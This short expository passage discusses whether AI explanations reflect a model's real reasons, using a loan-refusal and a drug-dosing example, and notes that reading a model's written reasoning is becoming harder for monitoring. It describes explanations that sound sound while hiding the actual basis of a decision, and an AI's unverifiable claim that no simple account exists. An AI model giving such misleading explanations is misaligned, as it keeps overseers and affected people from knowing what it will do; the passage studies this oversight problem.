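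Whether the translation follows the first model's actual reasoning hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because a correct argument is correct wherever it came from. It matters much more if people want to predict what the AI will do next. For example, a bank's network might refuse a woman a loan because of her postcode, while the translator gives a sound argument based on her income. A regulator who checked the argument would learn that the refusal was reasonable, but not that the network would also have refused her neighbours.

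People currently get some insight into a model's reasons by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged in its September 2026 safety overview of the model that its written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A student can test whether an explanation matches the real reasons by using it to predict new cases, preferably ones the teacher didn't choose. Suppose an AI tells the doctor that the dosing program mostly responds to how quickly a patient's kidneys clear the drug. She can pick a hundred patients, write down the doses she expects, and compare them with the program's. If she is nearly always right, she has learned something real about the program, even if the explanation leaves a lot out.

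If the dosing program has an account short enough for a doctor to learn, a superhuman AI would be much more likely than she is to find it, and she could check it in this way. But the AI might report that it had searched thoroughly and that no such account exists. She couldn't use her hundred patients to confirm that, and there may be no certificate that would confirm it.
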